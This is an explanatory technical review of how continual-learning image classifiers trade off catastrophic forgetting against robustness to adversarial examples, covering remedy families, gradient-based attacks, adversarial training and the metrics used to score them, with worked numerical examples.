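# Adversarial robustness of classifiers trained with continual-learning methods

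## Catastrophic forgetting, its remedies, and adversarial attacks

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Training adjusts the network's weights, often millions of numbers, until it labels most of a large set of example pictures correctly. Such networks have two well-known weaknesses. One is catastrophic forgetting, a sharp drop in accuracy on old classes when the network learns new ones. The other is vulnerability to adversarial examples. These are pictures with a small, deliberate alteration, often too faint for a person to notice, that can change the label the network returns.

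Continual learning means training one model on a sequence of tasks, with little or no access to data from earlier tasks. Its methods exist mainly to limit forgetting, and most of their designers tested them on unmodified images. A classifier that has to keep learning after its release faces both forgetting and adversarial attacks, and a remedy for one may worsen the other. Almost all the evidence on this comes from small classifiers trained on images a few dozen pixels across, so it is a weak guide to much larger systems.

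### Forgetting on ten classes

A common demonstration uses CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as airplane, bird, cat and truck. Split-CIFAR10 divides these classes into five tasks of two. In *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet18, a standard 18-layer image network, on the five tasks one after another, with 50 passes over each.

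In *Adversarial Robust Memory-Based Continual Learner*, Mi, Tang and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of sequence with plain fine-tuning, which has no protection against forgetting. After the fifth task, the network classified 19.66% of the test images correctly, compared with 91.81% for joint training on all ten classes at once. The last task contains two of the ten classes, so a network that classified those two almost perfectly but could no longer recognize the other eight would score just under 20%.

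Gradient descent nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss, a number that measures how wrong the current answers are. Catastrophic forgetting happens because the loss during the second task covers only second-task pictures, so nothing keeps the weights near the values that suited the first. Hinton and colleagues guessed in 1986 that the many small updates would mostly cancel out in their effect on old tasks, according to the review chapter *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024). But McCloskey and Cohen in 1989, and Ratcliff in 1990, found drastic forgetting even after a small amount of new training. The same network can learn both tasks when training mixes them, so a lack of capacity does not explain the forgetting.

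### Task-, class- and domain-incremental settings

Forgetting appears more or less severe depending on what information the model is given at test time. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (van de Ven and Tolias, 2019) distinguishes three settings, and most later work uses its names for them.

In the task-incremental setting, the model receives the name of the task along with the image. If the second task of Split-CIFAR10 was birds and cats, the model only has to choose between those two classes. In the class-incremental setting, it receives only the image and must choose among all classes seen so far, up to ten by the end. In the domain-incremental setting, the labels stay the same while the kind of input changes, and the model again doesn't receive the task name at test time. In Rotated MNIST, for example, the model classifies handwritten digits across 20 tasks, each of which rotates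 the digits by a different random angle.

The same sequence of tasks can be used for task-incremental, domain-incremental and class-incremental tests. Suppose each task contains two digits, first 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on. In a task-incremental test, the classifier chooses between the two digits of a given pair, such as 0 and 1. In a domain-incremental test, it decides whether the digit is even or odd. In a class-incremental test, it chooses among all ten digits.

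Plain fine-tuning in Mi and colleagues' experiment scored 66.84% in the task-incremental setting and 19.66% in the class-incremental one. The higher score is still low, since guessing between two classes would score 50% and joint training reached 98.17%. The class-incremental setting is harder because the model has to work out which task an image belongs to as well as which class within it. Van de Ven and colleagues note that identifying the task is often the main difficulty, because the network never sees classes from different tasks together. In the task-incremental setting, training a separate network for each task prevents forgetting, so the challenge is to do better than that with less storage and computation.

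### The families of remedies

**Weight penalties** add a term to the loss that discourages changes to weights that mattered before. The best known is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), from Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. After task A, the network learns task B by minimising

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_B + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(w_i - a_i)^2$$

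Here $L_B$ is the ordinary loss on task B, $w_i$ is the current value of weight $i$, and $a_i$ is its value at the end of task A. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one. $F_i$ comes from the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix and estimates how steeply task A's loss would rise if weight $i$ moved. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that ties each weight to its old value and is stiffer where $F_i$ is larger. The formula comes from a Bayesian argument in which what the network learned from task A becomes the prior for task B, approximated by a Gaussian centred on the old weights.

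In a test on MNIST digits with shuffled pixels, penalizing changes to all weights equally preserved the first task fairly well but left the network too little freedom to learn the second. Scaling the penalty by each weight's Fisher information let the network learn the second task while retaining the first. Synaptic intelligence (SI) uses the same kind of penalty but estimates each weight's importance during training.

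**Distillation** protects the network's outputs and lets the weights move. Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, gave the method usually shortened to LwF. Before training on a new task, they run the new pictures through the old network and record the probabilities it assigns to the old classes. Training then minimises the ordinary loss on the new labels plus

$$\mathcal{L}_{old} = -\sum_i y'_i \log \hat{y}'_i$$

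where $y'$ comes from the recorded probabilities and $\hat{y}'$ from the current ones. The prime marks a softening step: raise each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescale so that they sum to one. With $T = 2$, which Li and Hoiem used, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.75 and 0.25, so the less likely classes weigh more in the comparison. The method needs no old pictures, which is its attraction and also its weak point, since photographs of ships may say little about how the old network separated birds from cats.

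**Replay** keeps some old data after all. In experience replay (ER), as Chaudhry, Rohrbach and colleagues (2019), in *On Tiny Episodic Memories in Continual Learning*, describe it, every update draws one batch from the current task and another of the same size from a buffer, a small store of earlier examples, and takes a single gradient step on the two together. If $B$ is the batch from the current data $D_t$ and $B'$ the batch from the buffer $\mathcal{M}$, each with $K$ examples, the step lowers their average loss:

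$$\frac{1}{2K}\left(\sum_{(x,y)\in B} \ell(f_\theta(x), y) + \sum_{(x,y)\in B'} \ell(f_\theta(x), y)\right)$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the network's weights together, $f_\theta(x)$ is its output for picture $x$, $y$ is the correct label and $\ell$ is the loss on one example. A common rule for filling the buffer, reservoir sampling, gives every example seen so far the same chance of being in it. Very little storage goes a long way. With one stored example per class, Chaudhry and colleagues report accuracy gains of 7% to 17% across four benchmarks.

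Several replay variants recur in the robustness literature. Dark experience replay (DER), from Buzzega and colleagues, stores the network's raw output scores (logits) for each buffered picture and penalises the squared distance between those and the current scores. DER++ also trains on the correct labels. iCaRL combines a buffer with distillation and classifies a picture by the nearest class average. Deep generative replay (DGR) trains a second network to imitate old examples. DER and iCaRL are as much distillation as replay, so the boundaries between families are loose.

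**Parameter isolation** gives each task its own weights or a subset of them. *PackNet* (Mallya and Lazebnik, 2017) trains on the first task, sets the smallest half or three-quarters of the weights in each layer to zero, then briefly retrains the rest and freezes them. The second task trains the zeroed weights and can also use the frozen ones. A mask records which weights each task uses, so the system must be told the task at test time to apply the right mask. Progressive networks add new layers for every task and link them to the frozen old ones, so the model keeps growing. In both designs, the first task's classifier stays the same after its weights are frozen, so later training cannot reduce its accuracy on clean or attacked images.

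**Gradient projection** leaves the loss alone and changes the update. If the columns of a matrix $M$ form an orthonormal basis for the directions in weight space that matter for earlier tasks, the training step uses

$$\bar{g} = g - MM^{\top}g$$

in place of the gradient $g$. The subtraction removes whatever part of the step points along a protected direction. Gradient projection memory (GPM) is the usual example.

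### Adversarial examples and how to find them

An attacker who could change a picture without limit could replace it with a different one, so researchers limit the size of the change. The most common limit caps the change to any single input value at epsilon ($\varepsilon$). A colour picture has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue, usually scaled from 0 to 1. A typical epsilon is 8/255, or about 3% of that range. The attacks most often used on continual learners also assume that the attacker has the model's weights and can therefore compute gradients.

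The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) spends the whole budget in one step. In the notation of Kim and Lee (2025), in *Exploring Cross-Stage Adversarial Transferability in Class-Incremental Continual Learning*, it computes

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

where $J$ is the loss for picture $x$ with correct label $y$, and $\nabla_x$ is the gradient with respect to the picture. Training uses gradients to change the weights so that the loss falls; FGSM holds the weights still and changes the picture so that the loss rises.

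A classifier with two inputs is small enough to attack by hand. Let its score be $s = 2x_1 - 3x_2$, and let it answer "cat" when $s$ is positive and "dog" when $s$ is negative. The input $x = (0.6,\ 0.3)$ is a cat, and the score is $1.2 - 0.9 = 0.3$, so the answer is right. With the usual logistic loss, $J = \log(1 + e^{-s})$, the gradient with respect to the input is $-\frac{1}{1+e^{s}}\,(2, -3)$, which comes to about $(-0.85,\ 1.28)$. FGSM keeps only the signs, $(-1, +1)$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the attacked input is

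$$x' = (0.6 - 0.1,\ 0.3 + 0.1) = (0.5,\ 0.4)$$

and the new score is $1.0 - 1.2 = -0.2$. The classifier now answers "dog".

The score fell by 0.5, which is epsilon times the sum of the absolute weights, $0.1 \times (2 + 3)$. Tiny changes are enough on real pictures because this sum includes a weight for every input value, and a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 of them. If a linear classifier's weights all have the same size $m$, an attack at 8/255 shifts the score by about $96m$. Changes of the same size with random signs would mostly cancel and typically shift it by less than $2m$.

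On a linear classifier FGSM finds the worst change the budget allows. A deep network bends, and the gradient at the original picture may point the wrong way a short distance off. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x^{\tau+1} = \Pi_{B_\varepsilon(x)}\left(x^{\tau} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^{\tau}, y))\right)$$

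The step size is $\alpha$, and $\Pi$ is the projection that moves any value more than epsilon from its original value back to the limit. With $\alpha = 0.04$, the cat above moves to $(0.56,\ 0.34)$ and then to $(0.52,\ 0.38)$. A third step would take it to $(0.48,\ 0.42)$, which is beyond the limit, so the projection moves it back to $(0.5,\ 0.4)$. PGD-20 is PGD with 20 steps.

Both methods depend on useful gradients. Some models have gradients that mislead the attack, a condition called gradient obfuscation, and such a model looks more robust than it is. AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, is partly a guard against this:

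- APGD-CE is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, run on the ordinary cross-entropy loss.
- APGD-DLR is the same procedure on a loss built from differences between the logits, which stays informative when the network is very confident.
- FAB, the fast adaptive boundary attack, searches for the smallest change that carries the picture across the boundary to another class.
- Square changes random square patches and keeps those that help, using only the model's outputs and no gradients.

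An image counts as withstanding AutoAttack only if all four of its attacks fail. Accuracy under AutoAttack is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because a stronger attack might succeed where these four failed, although Kim and Lee call the result a lower bound on robustness. A guaranteed minimum requires certified robustness, a proof that no change within epsilon alters the prediction for a given input.

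### Adversarial training

The standard defence is to train on attacked pictures. Mi and colleagues write the objective as

$$\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left(\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)\right)$$

The inner maximization finds the most damaging change $\delta$ within the budget, and the outer minimization finds weights that perform well despite it. Solving the inner problem exactly is infeasible for a deep network, so in practice PGD approximates the solution. For each batch, the training program attacks the current model, then updates the weights on the attacked images with their correct labels. It must generate new attacks as training proceeds because the damaging directions change with the weights. This requires considerably more computation, since ten PGD steps add ten gradient computations to each update. To combine this method with replay,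 one replaces $D$ by $D_t \cup \mathcal{M}$ and attacks the buffered images too.

Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy (accuracy on unmodified images) even without forgetting. When Mi and colleagues trained jointly on all ten CIFAR-10 classes, adversarial training reduced clean accuracy from 91.81% to 79.33% and raised accuracy under PGD-20 from 0.00% to 50.93%. Accuracy under attack was 74.63% when the model was given the task at test time. Giving the task leaves an attacker one wrong label to aim for instead of nine, so robustness scores, like forgetting, depend on the setting.

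### Protection against forgetting and against attack

In the work described above, the attacker alters images at test time and leaves the training data unchanged. Three other lines of research use the same terms. *Catastrophic Learning* (Kluss and Bunzel, 2026) studies poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the data from which a continual learner is still learning. *Adversarial Targeted Forgetting in Regularization and Generative Based Continual Learning Models* (Umer and Polikar, 2021) examines backdoors, which are hidden patterns in the training data that later let the attacker trigger a chosen wrong label. *Defense without Forgetting* (Zhou and Hua, 2024) studies "continual adversarial defence", in which the classes stay fixed and the model faces a sequence of attacks, so forgetting means losing the defence against an earlier attack.

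One open question is whether protecting a classifier against forgetting as it learns a sequence of tasks makes it easier or harder to attack. Either is plausible. A weight penalty or a distillation loss keeps the network close to its earlier state, including its flaws, so if the earlier training produced no robustness, there is none to preserve. If the earlier tasks did include adversarial training, these methods might preserve robustness along with accuracy. They might also fail to, because the Fisher weights and the recorded outputs ordinarily come from clean images, and a network can keep its answers on those images while its answers on slightly perturbed versions change. Robustness can certainly be lost, and *Towards Adversarially Robust Continual Learning* (2023) identifies catastrophic forgetting of robustness as a separate problem. In Mi and colleagues' class-incremental runs, plain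 fine-tuning with adversarial training on every task ended with 15.65% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 50.93% for joint training.

With ER, a replay method, and a buffer of 200 images, forgetting was worse with adversarial training. Clean accuracy on earlier tasks fell by an average of 80.58 points with it and 60.00 without it. In a network with no protection against forgetting, the average fall was 91.93 points with adversarial training and 96.39 without it, but this comparison is less informative because such a network forgets almost everything either way.

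## How robustness and forgetting are scored

Nearly all the scores for continual learners come from one table of accuracies. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, described how to build it: each time the model finishes a task, test it on every task and enter the results as a new row. At the time, they wrote, most work on sequences of tasks reported only an average across tasks. With invented numbers, a run of three tasks might look like this:

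| Accuracy (%) | On task 1 | On task 2 | On task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on task 1 | 90 | – | – |
| After training on task 2 | 60 | 92 | – |
| After training on task 3 | 30 | 50 | 94 |

Let $R_{i,j}$ be the accuracy on task $j$ after training on task $i$. The diagonal (90, 92, 94) gives the accuracy on each task immediately after training on it, and the bottom row gives the accuracy on each task after all training is finished.

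### Final average accuracy

Final average accuracy is the mean of the bottom row. For $T$ tasks,

$$\text{FAA} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} R_{T,t}$$

which comes to 58% in the example. To get the robust version, researchers attack the test images and fill in the table again, as Ru, Cao and colleagues (2024) did in *Maintaining Adversarial Robustness in Continuous Learning*. A single robust accuracy for a continual learner is usually this average.

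An average accuracy of 58% could come from a model that scores 58% on every task or from one that has nearly lost the first task and does very well on the last. In *Enhancing Robustness in Incremental Learning with Adversarial Training*, Cho, Lee and Kim (2025) trained models on Split-CIFAR100, which divides 100 classes into ten tasks, and attacked them with PGD-20 after the final task. Adversarial training combined with EWC averaged 2.78%, below the 4.82% for adversarial training with no protection against forgetting. Yet the unprotected model's accuracy on the first task collapsed completely once later training began, while the EWC model kept some of it. A model can forget more and still have the higher average, because high accuracy on the newest task can outweigh a little retention on the oldest.

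### Backward transfer and forgetting

Two scores measure the loss directly. Backward transfer, which Lopez-Paz and Ranzato introduced, compares the bottom row with the diagonal:

$$\text{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\left(R_{T,t} - R_{t,t}\right)$$

Backward transfer excludes the last task because no training follows it. In the example, task 1 lost 60 points and task 2 lost 42, so backward transfer is −51. A positive value would mean that later training had improved performance on the earlier tasks.

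Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, measured the loss from the best accuracy the model ever had on a task before the end:

$$\text{Forgetting} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\left(\max_{l<T} R_{l,t} - R_{T,t}\right)$$

In their example, accuracy on the first task goes from 0.7 to 0.8, then to 0.6 and 0.5, over four tasks. Forgetting is 0.3, but backward transfer is only −0.2 because it ignores the temporary gain. When accuracy falls from the start, as it usually does without protection, the two scores differ only in sign. High forgetting is bad and high backward transfer is good, which is easy to mix up when comparing tables from different papers.

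A model that never learned a task has nothing to forget, so a poor model can do well on both scores. In Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's experiments on rotated digits, a separate small network for each task had a backward transfer of zero but an average accuracy of 0.56 after one pass over the data. A shared network with its own input layer for each task forgot slightly, with a backward transfer of −0.02, but reached an accuracy of 0.76. Chaudhry and colleagues therefore added a score for the failure to learn, which they called intransigence. It is the accuracy of a jointly trained model on a task minus the continual learner's accuracy on that task just after learning it.

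Few robustness papers report intransigence, but readers can recover most of it. Rearranging the formulas for final average accuracy and backward transfer gives the mean of the diagonal:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} R_{t,t} = \text{FAA} - \frac{T-1}{T}\,\text{BWT}$$

In the three-task example this is $58 + \frac{2}{3}\times 51 = 92$. The same calculation explains why Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's plain network seemed to forget so much more with extra training on their 20 rotated-digit tasks. With one pass over each task, accuracy was 0.53 and backward transfer was −0.08. With five passes, they were 0.43 and −0.40. Average accuracy just after learning rose from about 0.61 to 0.81, so the network had more accuracy to lose, and it also lost a larger share of it.

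Plotting forgetting against average accuracy is a simple way to spot methods that forget little because they learned little. *Unlocking Patch-Level Features for CLIP-Based Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) does this for classifiers built from a pretrained image-and-text model. Such methods appear in the corner with low forgetting and low accuracy, well away from the good methods.

In the class-incremental setting, measured forgetting also rises because the model must choose among more classes as training proceeds. Just after the first task of Split-CIFAR10, the model in effect chooses between the two classes it has seen. At the end it chooses among ten, which is harder even for a model that remembers everything. Joint training shows the size of this effect because a jointly trained model has no earlier tasks to forget. With adversarial training, Mi and colleagues' joint model scored about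 24 points lower under PGD-20 when it had to choose among all ten classes. Some of the robust forgetting in class-incremental results would therefore appear even if the model lost nothing it had learned.

### Robust backward transfer

Robust backward transfer applies the same subtraction to attacked images. If $RA_{i,j}$ is the robust accuracy on task $j$ after training on task $i$, Cho and colleagues' definition is

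$$\text{R-BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\left(RA_{T,t} - RA_{t,t}\right)$$

Each entry needs a new attack on the model at that point. *Streaming Adversarial Robustness in Fuzzy ARTMAP* (Cairns, Brito da Silva and colleagues, 2026) adopts this as a principle for a different kind of classifier that matches inputs to stored category templates and sees each training example once. Training moves the boundaries between classes, so an image that fooled an intermediate version may no longer fool the final one. Accuracy on these old attacks can therefore overstate the final model's robustness to an attacker who has access to it.

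The weakness of backward transfer carries over to attacked images. Cho and colleagues' results on Split-CIFAR10, without a buffer, rank two methods in opposite orders:

| Method, with adversarial training | Robust backward transfer | Final accuracy under PGD (%) | Mean accuracy under PGD just after learning (%), calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection against forgetting | −72.36 | 16.30 | 74.2 |
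| EWC | −58.98 | 8.47 | 55.7 |

EWC is better by 13 points on robust backward transfer but has about half the final robust accuracy. The last column, from the formula for the diagonal, shows that the EWC model was much less robust on each new task to begin with, so it had less to lose. It also kept a smaller share of its initial average, about 15% against 22%. Robust backward transfer alone would suggest that EWC had preserved robustness better. Cho and colleagues also define gradient forgetting and Hessian forgetting, which measure changes in the slope and curvature of the model's outputs around old test images.

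### Attack success rate

Attack success rate starts from the images that the model classifies correctly before the attack. Where $x'$ is the attacked version of image $x$ and $y$ is the correct label,

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{number of images with } f(x) = y \text{ and } f(x') \ne y}{\text{number of images with } f(x) = y}$$

Kim and Lee chose this metric over accuracy because forgetting already lowers a continual learner's accuracy. The model misclassifies images from forgotten classes even without an attack, so counting those errors as successful attacks would confuse forgetting with a lack of robustness.

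If images that were wrong before the attack also count as wrong after it, the two measures are linked:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \text{clean accuracy} \times (1 - \text{ASR})$$

They can still put two methods in opposite orders. Suppose two continual learners face the same 100 test images:

| | Correct before attack | Correct after attack | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
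| Method A | 80 | 32 | 32% | 60% |
| Method B | 40 | 24 | 24% | 40% |

Method A gives more correct answers under attack. The attacker overturns a smaller share of method B's correct answers, but B had half as many to start with. If B has forgotten half its classes, its lower attack success rate is not evidence of robustness on those classes, because the rate counts only pictures the model classified correctly before the attack. In the extreme case, a classifier that answers "cat" for every picture has an attack success rate of zero, since no change to the picture changes the answer.

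Forgetting also changes which images count toward the attack success rate. After plain fine-tuning on Split-CIFAR10, nearly all correctly classified images belong to the last two classes, so in practice the rate is a score for the last task. A replay method that remembers more is scored on a broader and probably harder set of images. When Kim and Lee attack the final model with images made on an earlier version, they use only the classes that version had already learned, so success rates for attacks from different versions are also measured on different sets of test images.

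Reporting clean accuracy alongside the attack success rate lets the reader convert one measure into the other. The checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) includes this step. Cairns and colleagues go further by limiting their main results to images that the model initially classifies correctly and giving results for all images in an appendix.

### Several attacks, or a proof

When researchers run more than one attack, the checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends taking the worst result on each image before averaging over images. Suppose one attack fools the model on half of the test images and another fools it on the other half. Accuracy is 50% under each attack alone, so a table that lists the attacks separately or reports only the stronger one would show 50%. But an attacker who can choose the better attack for each image would reduce accuracy to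 0%, and taking the worst result on each image gives this figure. AutoAttack combines its four attacks in this way.

A certified score is calculated without running an attack. *SHIELD* (Krukowski, Gorczyca and colleagues, 2025) passes the whole range of permitted images through the network at once to get a lower and an upper limit for each class's output score. If the lower limit for the correct class is above the upper limits for all the others, no change within epsilon can alter the classifier's answer. *SHIELD*'s definition for a continual learner requires this for every example of every task so far, so the learner does not meet it if even one image fails this test. The share of test images that pass is more informative, though loose limits can cause an image to fail even when no successful attack on it exists. For comparisons with other methods, *SHIELD* also uses accuracy under PGD and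 AutoAttack.

### The cost of adversarial training for a replay method

Mi and colleagues define three further scores to show what happens when continual learning and adversarial training come together. With the label AT for a model trained adversarially, "clean" for unmodified images and "adv" for attacked ones, they are:

$$\text{CRD} = \text{FAA}_{\text{clean}} - \text{FAA}^{\text{AT}}_{\text{clean}}$$

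$$\text{FRI} = \text{Forgetting}^{\text{AT}}_{\text{clean}} - \text{Forgetting}_{\text{clean}}$$

$$\text{RRD} = \left(\text{FAA}^{\text{joint, AT}}_{\text{adv}} - \text{FAA}^{\text{joint}}_{\text{adv}}\right) - \left(\text{FAA}^{\text{AT}}_{\text{adv}} - \text{FAA}_{\text{adv}}\right)$$

Clean relative decrease (CRD) is how much adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. Forgetting relative increase (FRI) is how much it increases forgetting on clean images. Robust relative decrease (RRD) is how far the gain in robustness falls short of the gain from adversarial training on all tasks at once. All three are differences in percentage points, despite the word "relative" in their names. Mi and colleagues average each one over the class-incremental and task-incremental settings.

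Their results for experience replay on Split-CIFAR10, with 200 stored images and PGD-20 as the attack, show how the scores work:

| Experience replay, 200 stored images | Class-incremental, clean | Class-incremental, attacked | Task-incremental, clean | Task-incremental, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final average accuracy, ordinary training | 48.80 | 0.27 | 92.89 | 0.01 |
| Final average accuracy, adversarial training | 28.18 | 17.86 | 84.49 | 44.30 |
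| Forgetting, ordinary training | 60.00 | 12.60 | 5.00 | 13.78 |
| Forgetting, adversarial training | 80.58 | 69.58 | 10.23 | 36.89 |

Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by 20.62 points in the class-incremental setting and 8.40 in the task-incremental one, so the clean relative decrease is their mean, 14.51. Joint training, which involves no continual learning, also loses 12.48 and 3.37 points, a mean of 7.92. The remaining drop of about 6.6 points comes from combining adversarial training with continual learning, and averages 8.1 points in the class-incremental setting and 5.0 in the task-incremental one.

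The subtraction is useful but rough, because it assumes that a model at 48.80% can lose points as easily as one at 91.81%. The results for plain fine-tuning show that this assumption can fail badly. The clean relative decrease there is only 0.91, less than for joint training, and the same subtraction would give an added loss of accuracy of −7 points. The result is negative because a network that has already forgotten four tasks out of five has very little accuracy left to lose, not because continual learning makes adversarial training less harmful. Replay with 200 images is partly in the same position, so 6.6 points may understate the added loss. Adversarial training removes 42% of the starting accuracy in the class-incremental setting, compared with 14% for joint training.

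**Forgetting.** The increases are 20.58 and 5.23 points, with a mean of 12.91. Some of the 20.58-point class-incremental increase may come from the growing number of classes. With joint training, choosing among ten classes instead of two lowers clean accuracy by about 6 points after ordinary training and 15 after adversarial training. Based on that difference, up to 9 of the 20.58 points could reflect the harder choice, and the rest would be additional forgetting.

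Adversarial training raises joint training's accuracy under attack by 50.93 and 74.63 points, and replay's by 17.59 and 44.29. The differences are 33.34 and 30.34, and the formula averages them to give a robust relative decrease of 31.84. The published figure is 31.70, which matches a simpler calculation that leaves out the small accuracy of the undefended models. The discrepancy is trivial here but larger for plain fine-tuning, where the published value is 41.10 and the formula gives 45.91. For replay with 5,120 stored images, the published 18.80 fits neither calculation, and the formula gives about 20.9. The underlying accuracies are therefore a safer basis for comparison than this summary score.

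The last two rows of the table show that, in the class-incremental setting, the undefended model forgets only 12.60 points under attack, while the adversarially trained one forgets 69.58. This doesn't mean that adversarial training makes robustness less durable, because the undefended model had little robustness to lose. Its final accuracy under attack averages 0.27% over five tasks, so its average over the first four cannot exceed 0.34%. Adding back the 12.60 points of forgetting puts its average peak on those four tasks at no more than 13%, which means it lost at least 97% of its robustness on them. The adversarially trained model must have reached an average peak of at least 69.58% on the same tasks to lose that much, and its final accuracy under attack was still much higher than the undefended model's.

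### Three reference points for robust accuracy

A robust accuracy of 44.30% sounds like a partial success, and 17.86% like a small one. Whether they are depends on what a trivial model would score, what a model with no memory would score, and what the same defence achieves when all the data are available together. For Split-CIFAR10 the comparison looks like this:

| Accuracy under attack (%) | Class-incremental | Task-incremental |
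|---|---|---|
| Same answer for every image | 10 | 50 |
| Perfect on the last task, constant answers on the others | 20 | 60 |
| Plain fine-tuning with adversarial training | 15.65 | 27.71 |
| Experience replay (200 images) with adversarial training | 17.86 | 44.30 |
| Joint adversarial training | 50.93 | 74.63 |

On a task with two equally common classes, a model that always gives the same answer is right half the time, and no attack can change that. Replay scores 44.30% under attack, so a constant guess would be more accurate, although Replay is far more useful on clean images, where it scores 84.49%. The accuracy of a constant guess falls as the number of classes per task rises, from 50% for two to 20% for five and 10% for ten. A task-incremental score of 44% under attack would therefore indicate much more robustness on ten-class tasks.

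Constant guessing can also be used to check the attack. If epsilon is large enough, the attacker can turn every picture into the same grey square, so the classifier has to give them all the same answer and its accuracy should be no better than chance. If accuracy at a very large epsilon is still above chance, the attack is not working properly, which is why *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* includes this test.

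A class-incremental model that recognizes only the newest of $T$ equal-sized tasks can score at most $100/T$ percent, or 20% with five tasks, on both clean and attacked images. Cho and colleagues found that most of the methods they tested without a buffer approached this ceiling on clean images. Replay's 17.86% under attack is below the ceiling, so a model could reach that score with no robustness on the first four tasks if it correctly classified about 89% of the attacked images from the fifth. Only the accuracies for the separate tasks could show whether this happened. In the task-incremental setting, the ceiling for such a model rises to 60% because it can still guess on the tasks it has forgotten. Replay's 56.59% is below that ceiling even with 5,120 stored images.

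Joint adversarial training is the upper reference, used to estimate how much of a continual learner's error comes from learning the tasks in sequence. It reaches only 50.93% accuracy on ten classes, so measuring the learner against perfect accuracy would overstate that error. Replay's class-incremental accuracy is about 33 points below the joint model's, and its task-incremental accuracy is about 30 points below the joint model's 74.63%. The comparison is fair only if both models use the same network, training attack and epsilon. A better form of adversarial training could raise the accuracy of both, so the joint result is not a strict limit.

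## Benchmarks and attack settings

Robust accuracies are comparable only if they were measured under comparable attacks. Most measurements on continual learners come from six studies, which use the same few image datasets but quite different attacks. In *Susceptibility of Continual Learning Against Adversarial Attacks*, Khan, Zaidi and colleagues (2023) aimed each attack at a particular wrong label. In the other five studies, any wrong label counts as a success.

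| Study | Setting | Defence during training | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | All three | None | FGSM, PGD, Carlini–Wagner |
| Ru and colleagues | Task-incremental | Input gradient regularization, adversarial training or defensive distillation | FGSM, PGD, AutoAttack |
| Cho and colleagues | Class-incremental | Adversarial training | PGD, AutoAttack |
| Mi and colleagues | Class- and task-incremental | None, or adversarial training | PGD, AutoAttack, RayS |
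| Kim and Lee | Class-incremental | None, or one of three methods based on adversarial training | FGSM, PGD, AutoAttack |
| Krukowski and colleagues | Mostly task-incremental | Interval training | FGSM, PGD, AutoAttack |

Carlini–Wagner is an iterative attack that looks for the smallest change producing the target label. RayS has no access to gradients and only queries the classifier, here up to 10,000 times. Input gradient regularization adds a penalty to the training loss based on how quickly the loss changes as the image changes. Interval training is the range-based method that *SHIELD* uses.

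### Datasets, networks and buffers

| Study | Datasets (tasks × classes per task) | Network | Buffer | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ru and colleagues | Permuted MNIST, Rotated MNIST, Split-CIFAR100 (10 × 10 each); Split-miniImageNet (10 × 5) | Small fully connected network; AlexNet; ResNet18 | 200 examples per task for the two replay methods | 5 |
| Cho and colleagues | Split-CIFAR10, Split-SVHN (5 × 2 each); Split-CIFAR100 (10 × 10); Split-TinyImageNet (10 × 20) | ResNet18; MobileNetV2 | 0, 500 or 2,000 | 4 for their own method, not reported for the rest |
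| Mi and colleagues | Split-CIFAR10 (5 × 2); Split-CIFAR100 (10 × 10); Split-TinyImageNet (10 × 20) | ResNet18; one vision transformer | 200 or 5,120 on CIFAR10; 500 or 2,000 on CIFAR100 | 3, or 2 on TinyImageNet |
| Kim and Lee | Split-MNIST (5 × 2); Split-CIFAR100 (10 × 10) | Fully connected network; ResNet variant | Not reported | Not reported |
| Krukowski and colleagues | The four used by Ru and colleagues; TinyImageNet (40 × 5) | Fully connected network; AlexNet; ResNet18 | None | 5, or 3 on miniImageNet; 2 for AutoAttack; 1 on TinyImageNet |

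Permuted MNIST shuffles the pixels of the digit images, with a different fixed shuffle for each task. SVHN contains photographed house numbers, and TinyImageNet contains 64 by 64 pixel photographs in 200 classes.

Studies that use the same dataset do not always divide it into the same tasks. Two of these studies divide TinyImageNet into ten tasks of 20 classes, and another divides it into 40 tasks of five. When the task is given, always guessing the same class therefore scores 5% with the first split and 20% with the second. *Towards Adversarially Robust Continual Learning* divides CIFAR-100 into five tasks of 20 classes, while the other studies use ten tasks of ten.

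Ru and colleagues changed their benchmarks less visibly, by giving every task its own first layer. Their method requires the first layer's response to old images to stay fixed, and freezing one shared layer made new tasks much harder to learn. For fairness, they also gave the competing methods separate first layers. But selecting the right first layer requires the task's identity, so even Permuted and Rotated MNIST, which are usually domain-incremental, become task-incremental. The separate layers also give every method in these experiments, including plain fine-tuning, a small amount of parameter isolation.

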